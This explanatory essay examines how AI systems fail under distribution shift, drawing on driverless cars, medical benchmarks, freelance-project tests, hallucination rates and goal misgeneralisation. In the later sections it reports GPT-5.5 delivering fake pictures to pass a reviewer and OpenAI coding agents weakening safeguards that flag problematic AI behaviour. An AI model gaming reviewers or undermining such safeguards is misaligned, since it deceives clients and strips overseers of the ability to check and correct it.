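The Austin school district asked for a smaller restriction, that Waymo stop driving while school buses were running. Waymo refused, saying that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. A pause could cause injuries if people drove those miles instead. Waymo's national figures imply that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have. If 200 cars each drove 50 miles a day during bus hours, replacing them with human drivers would mean five or six more injury crashes in a 180-day school year. This assumes that the national figures hold in Austin, which the independent study gives some reason to doubt.

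But Waymo could have avoided streets with school bus stops for a few minutes around the scheduled times, instead of pausing service across the city. Koopman points out that school districts publish their bus stops and times, and that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Avoiding those streets would remove far fewer miles of driving than a citywide pause, so Waymo's low average crash rate is a weak argument against it.

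## General-purpose models on open-ended tasks

A driverless car only has to drive, whereas people ask general-purpose models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT to read scans, write software and design buildings, and no developer can list the requests in advance. These models' training data is also far more varied than that of the systems in the earlier cases. If systems fail on cases missing from their training data, one remedy is to include nearly every kind of case in that data. CLIP's results on new photographs suggest that this can work, at least for images.

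### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers who know the training data can state exactly how a test differs from it. Bo, Koniusz and Zhang (2026), in *General-purpose Medical Dense Prediction via Visual In-context Learning*, trained one model on several kinds of medical image and task. They tested it on MRI scans after training it on CT scans, on outlining structures in chest X-rays after training it only to locate them, and on counting objects, a task it had not been trained on. However, MRI scans may not have been entirely new to the model, because its image encoder, DINOv3, had already learned from a separate image collection that may have included some.

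Outsiders have no list of a commercial general-purpose model's training data, so they can't check whether a question resembles that data or calculate importance weights. Even with full disclosure, whether a question counts as new would depend on what one compares. Almost every long question is a new string of words on a topic that has come up before. A thousand diseases, a thousand drugs and a thousand earlier conditions make a billion combinations. A model may answer well about each disease, drug and condition separately and still have no training example of a particular patient's combination.

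### Leaked tests and altered questions

The opposite problem is test leakage, which means that the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Suppose a share c of the questions leaked and the model simply remembers those answers. If its accuracy on new questions is a, its test score is

score = c + (1 − c) × a

If a model answers 60% of unseen questions correctly, and a quarter of the test questions leaked into its training data, it will score 70%, assuming it gets every leaked question right. Searching the training data for copies would reveal the leak, but only the developer can do that. Outsiders can test the model on questions written after its training ended, or change old questions so that a remembered answer no longer helps.

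Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Accuracy fell for all six models, by 9 to 38 percentage points, and fell least for the two built to reason at length before answering. The models may have memorized the original answers, but the new questions may also be harder, since a model has to rule out every other option. "None of the other answers" may also rarely be correct in the exams that models learn from, which would itself be a distribution shift.

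Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *The Illusion of Readiness*, giving models picture questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with and without the pictures. GPT-5's accuracy was about 81% with them and 68% without. The text often describes the patient's age and symptoms, and the answer options narrow the choice, so much of the score is weak evidence that the model can read images. Without the pictures, GPT-5 still did better than chance on questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without them. It may have memorized some of the questions or learned patterns in how examiners write options. As with the hospital markers on chest X-rays, a high score did not show which information the model had used.

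Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures don't describe current models. Their methods still apply, and a developer who reports a model's score on a medical exam can easily also report its score when it takes the exam without the images.

### Hard radiology cases

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) tested general-purpose models on 50 difficult scans, asking for a diagnosis without a list of options. Radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%. Within three months, a newer model had scored 57% (*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). With 50 cases the margin of error is about 14 points, so the rise from 30% and the remaining gap to the radiologists are both real.

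The second version of the test has 200 cases and also measures whether a model recognises the limits of its ability. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring. A model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. A correct answer earns points according to the confidence, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model stakes w points on an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected score is

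w × p − w × (1 − p) = w × (2p − 1)

so it should answer only when p is above one half.

The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 for each of the 200 cases. A model that is right in 57% of cases and always fully confident gets 114 right and 86 wrong, and scores 280 points. If it answered "I don't know" in half of the cases it gets wrong, it would score 710. The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but it scored fewer points than Claude Fable 5. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

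These results are somewhat dated, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models. The scoring rule is also lenient on overconfidence. The expected score rises in proportion to w whenever p is above one half, so a model maximizes its expected score by reporting full confidence in an answer that is only 55% likely to be right. A hospital would want a much higher probability before letting a model report a scan on its own.

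### Microsoft's simulated patients

To make a diagnosis, doctors read scans, but they also question the patient, order tests and change their minds. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that follows this process in simulation. Several AI agents act as a panel that asks for information, orders tests and debates the possible diagnoses.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians reached it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a separate set of typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

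The second comparison, on emergency cases, is more relevant to distribution shift. The journal's cases are published, so a model could have learned some of them, and editors choose them because they are unusual. The emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of hospital visits, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The lead over physicians was smaller on these cases but still large, so the use of unusual, published cases can't explain all of it. The same article reports that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and that Microsoft's panel of agents added to it.

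The physicians were generalists working alone, but a hospital would send most of the hard cases to a specialist or a team. The study therefore doesn't show that the system outperforms the people who would normally treat such patients.

A simulated case also differs from a real patient because someone has already examined the patient, chosen which facts to record and established a final diagnosis. A real patient may forget a symptom, describe it badly or have nothing seriously wrong. Rare diseases are also far more common among the journal's cases than in a clinic. Because of this prevalence shift, a system that does well on those cases could overestimate the chance of a rare disease in ordinary patients and order many unnecessary tests.

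The simulation also ends at the diagnosis, so it can't measure whether patients would get better treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments of the same patients.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests work that, unlike diagnosis, has no standard form of answer. Its 240 projects are real commissions from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and that the projects were worth more than $144,000 in total. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished work. Human judges compare this work with the professional's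 version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects accepted.

| Date | Best agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which puts two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21%. In thirteen months, the number of acceptable projects by the best agent rose from about 6 to about 99.

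Better models explain only part of the improvement. By July the agents also had a second agent that inspected each delivery as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, and the other models had $50. The improvement is useful to a client whatever caused it, but the scores reflect the inspections and budgets as well as the models.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) examined rejected work from the first agents in *Remote Labor Index*. About 46% of it was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and 15% was inconsistent (for example, a building changed shape between two views). Some deliveries had several faults. In many cases, the agents interpreted unfamiliar requests roughly correctly but couldn't produce what the client wanted or check whether they had.

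Later failures can be harder to see. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 delivered fake pictures of the finished model, which a judge could discover only by inspecting the geometry in the model file. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, tried replacing the human judges with AI. The AI judges had been calibrated on work by older models, and they overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three. This is a distribution shift for the judges, much like the one in Aberdeen, where the thresholds no longer suited the images after a software update. Anyone who tracks progress with automatic judges may therefore overestimate it.

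Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee, although two led its general index of AI ability.

### Uneven results within one job

An average over 23 fields hides differences, and results also vary widely within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often coding agents complete work that the company's own researchers hand to them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August to mid-October agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users.

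In October the agents also did worse on longer tasks, completing 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that the time a person needs for a project is a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI. A manager therefore can't use a task's length alone, or an agent's success at another part of the same job, to decide whether to delegate the task.

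Both of OpenAI's figures by length had risen since March, when they were 23% and 13%, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If researchers split their requests equally between monitoring and serving code, the overall success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the requests were for monitoring, it would be 66%, even if the agents had not changed. People who learn what an agent does badly and stop asking for it are in effect restricting the agent to an operational design domain. This is sensible, but it makes the success rate a poor measure of how the agent would handle requests from someone without that experience.

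### Guessing when the answer is missing

Users could rely on an uneven model more safely if it told them when it didn't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions a model fails to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

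*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November. A few weeks earlier, the same firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions. At a rate of 59%, it also gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, so 28% of its answers are wrong. At 4%, it gives fewer than two wrong answers, which is under 3% of its answers. The real models differ in how many questions they can answer, but the gap in wrong answers would be large in any case.

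All four are recent models from leading companies, so general ability alone doesn't determine how often a model guesses. Training probably has a large effect. When a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, guessing can only raise the score, so a developer who optimises for such tests will get a model that guesses. The rate has to be read together with accuracy, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%.

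There is some sign, from one model, that a habit of admitting ignorance about facts can extend to scans, though it need not. Meta had cut the hallucination rate of its Muse Spark 1.1 nearly in half by making it refuse more often, and The Decoder reports that this model was also the best in RadLE's second version at recognising which cases to hand to a radiologist. Its accuracy was not the highest. An out-of-distribution detector would not replace the ability to admit ignorance, because a question can be ordinary in form and still ask for a fact the model never learned.

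### Skill without the right aim

In most of these failures, the system does its task badly. But a system can also keep its skills in a new setting and use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this *goal misgeneralisation* and demonstrates it in a simple video game.

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to jump over pits and avoid enemies. The only reward is for touching a coin. Researchers trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but often ran past the coin to the end.

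In every training level, the agent earned the same reward whether it aimed to "get the coin" or "get to the end", so the reward did not favor the intended aim. This is the same underspecification described for chest X-rays, but here it concerns the agent's aim instead of a diagnostic clue. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because the two aims would still have earned the same reward. The team instead placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, so that running to the end of those levels no longer guaranteed the reward. The agent then missed the coin much less often.

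The remedy was easy because the team knew which two aims to separate. For a general-purpose model, nobody has a list of the aims that would have earned the same rewards in training. "Do what the client asked" and "deliver something the reviewer will accept" lead to the same behaviour when the reviewer checks carefully, but not when the reviewer looks only at pictures, as in GPT-5.5's 3D modelling project. Making convincing fakes takes skill, so incompetence alone doesn't explain what the model delivered. EconoTimes also reports that in October 2026 OpenAI found that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

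These incidents resemble CoinRun but may have a different cause. In CoinRun the reward was correct throughout, but the agent still learned the wrong aim. If reviewers sometimes rewarded good-looking fakes during a model's training, the reward itself was wrong, and the model learned to do what was rewarded. A faulty reward needs better checking during training, while goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun, needs training cases in which the right and wrong aims lead to different results. Published accounts of these incidents don't give enough detail to determine which problem occurred.

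### Is scale solving the problem?

The main evidence that it is comes from the speed of improvement. The best score on the first RadLE test nearly doubled in three months, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Developers didn't have to collect examples from each new field and retrain a separate system, as they do for a new scanner. Leakage also can't explain everything, because some of what models have produced didn't exist before for them to copy. In October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many with computer-checkable versions.

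Even the weaknesses people point to may be temporary. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgment about research. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

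One can accept all of this and still object that the remaining errors are harder to catch. Suppose an early model fails in 40 of 100 tasks, and the failures are so obvious that a reviewer catches 95% of them and misses two. A later model fails in only 10, but its failures look like good work, so the reviewer catches half and misses five. The later model fails a quarter as often but leaves more than twice as many errors undetected. These numbers are invented, but faked pictures and confident misdiagnoses are failures that look like good work.

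Reviewers may also get worse at catching a model's mistakes. The Decoder cites a Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. An observational study can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes can't assume they will stay as good at it as they were when the AI was introduced.

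The evidence that models are improving is much stronger than the evidence that their hidden errors are increasing. Nobody has measured the rate of hidden errors across many kinds of work, and accuracy scores can't show whether it is rising. The harm from a hidden error depends heavily on how soon someone can find it. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing the results, because a sign error had undermined an argument. But if a model misclassifies a malignant tumour as harmless with high confidence, the error may not be found until the patient falls ill.
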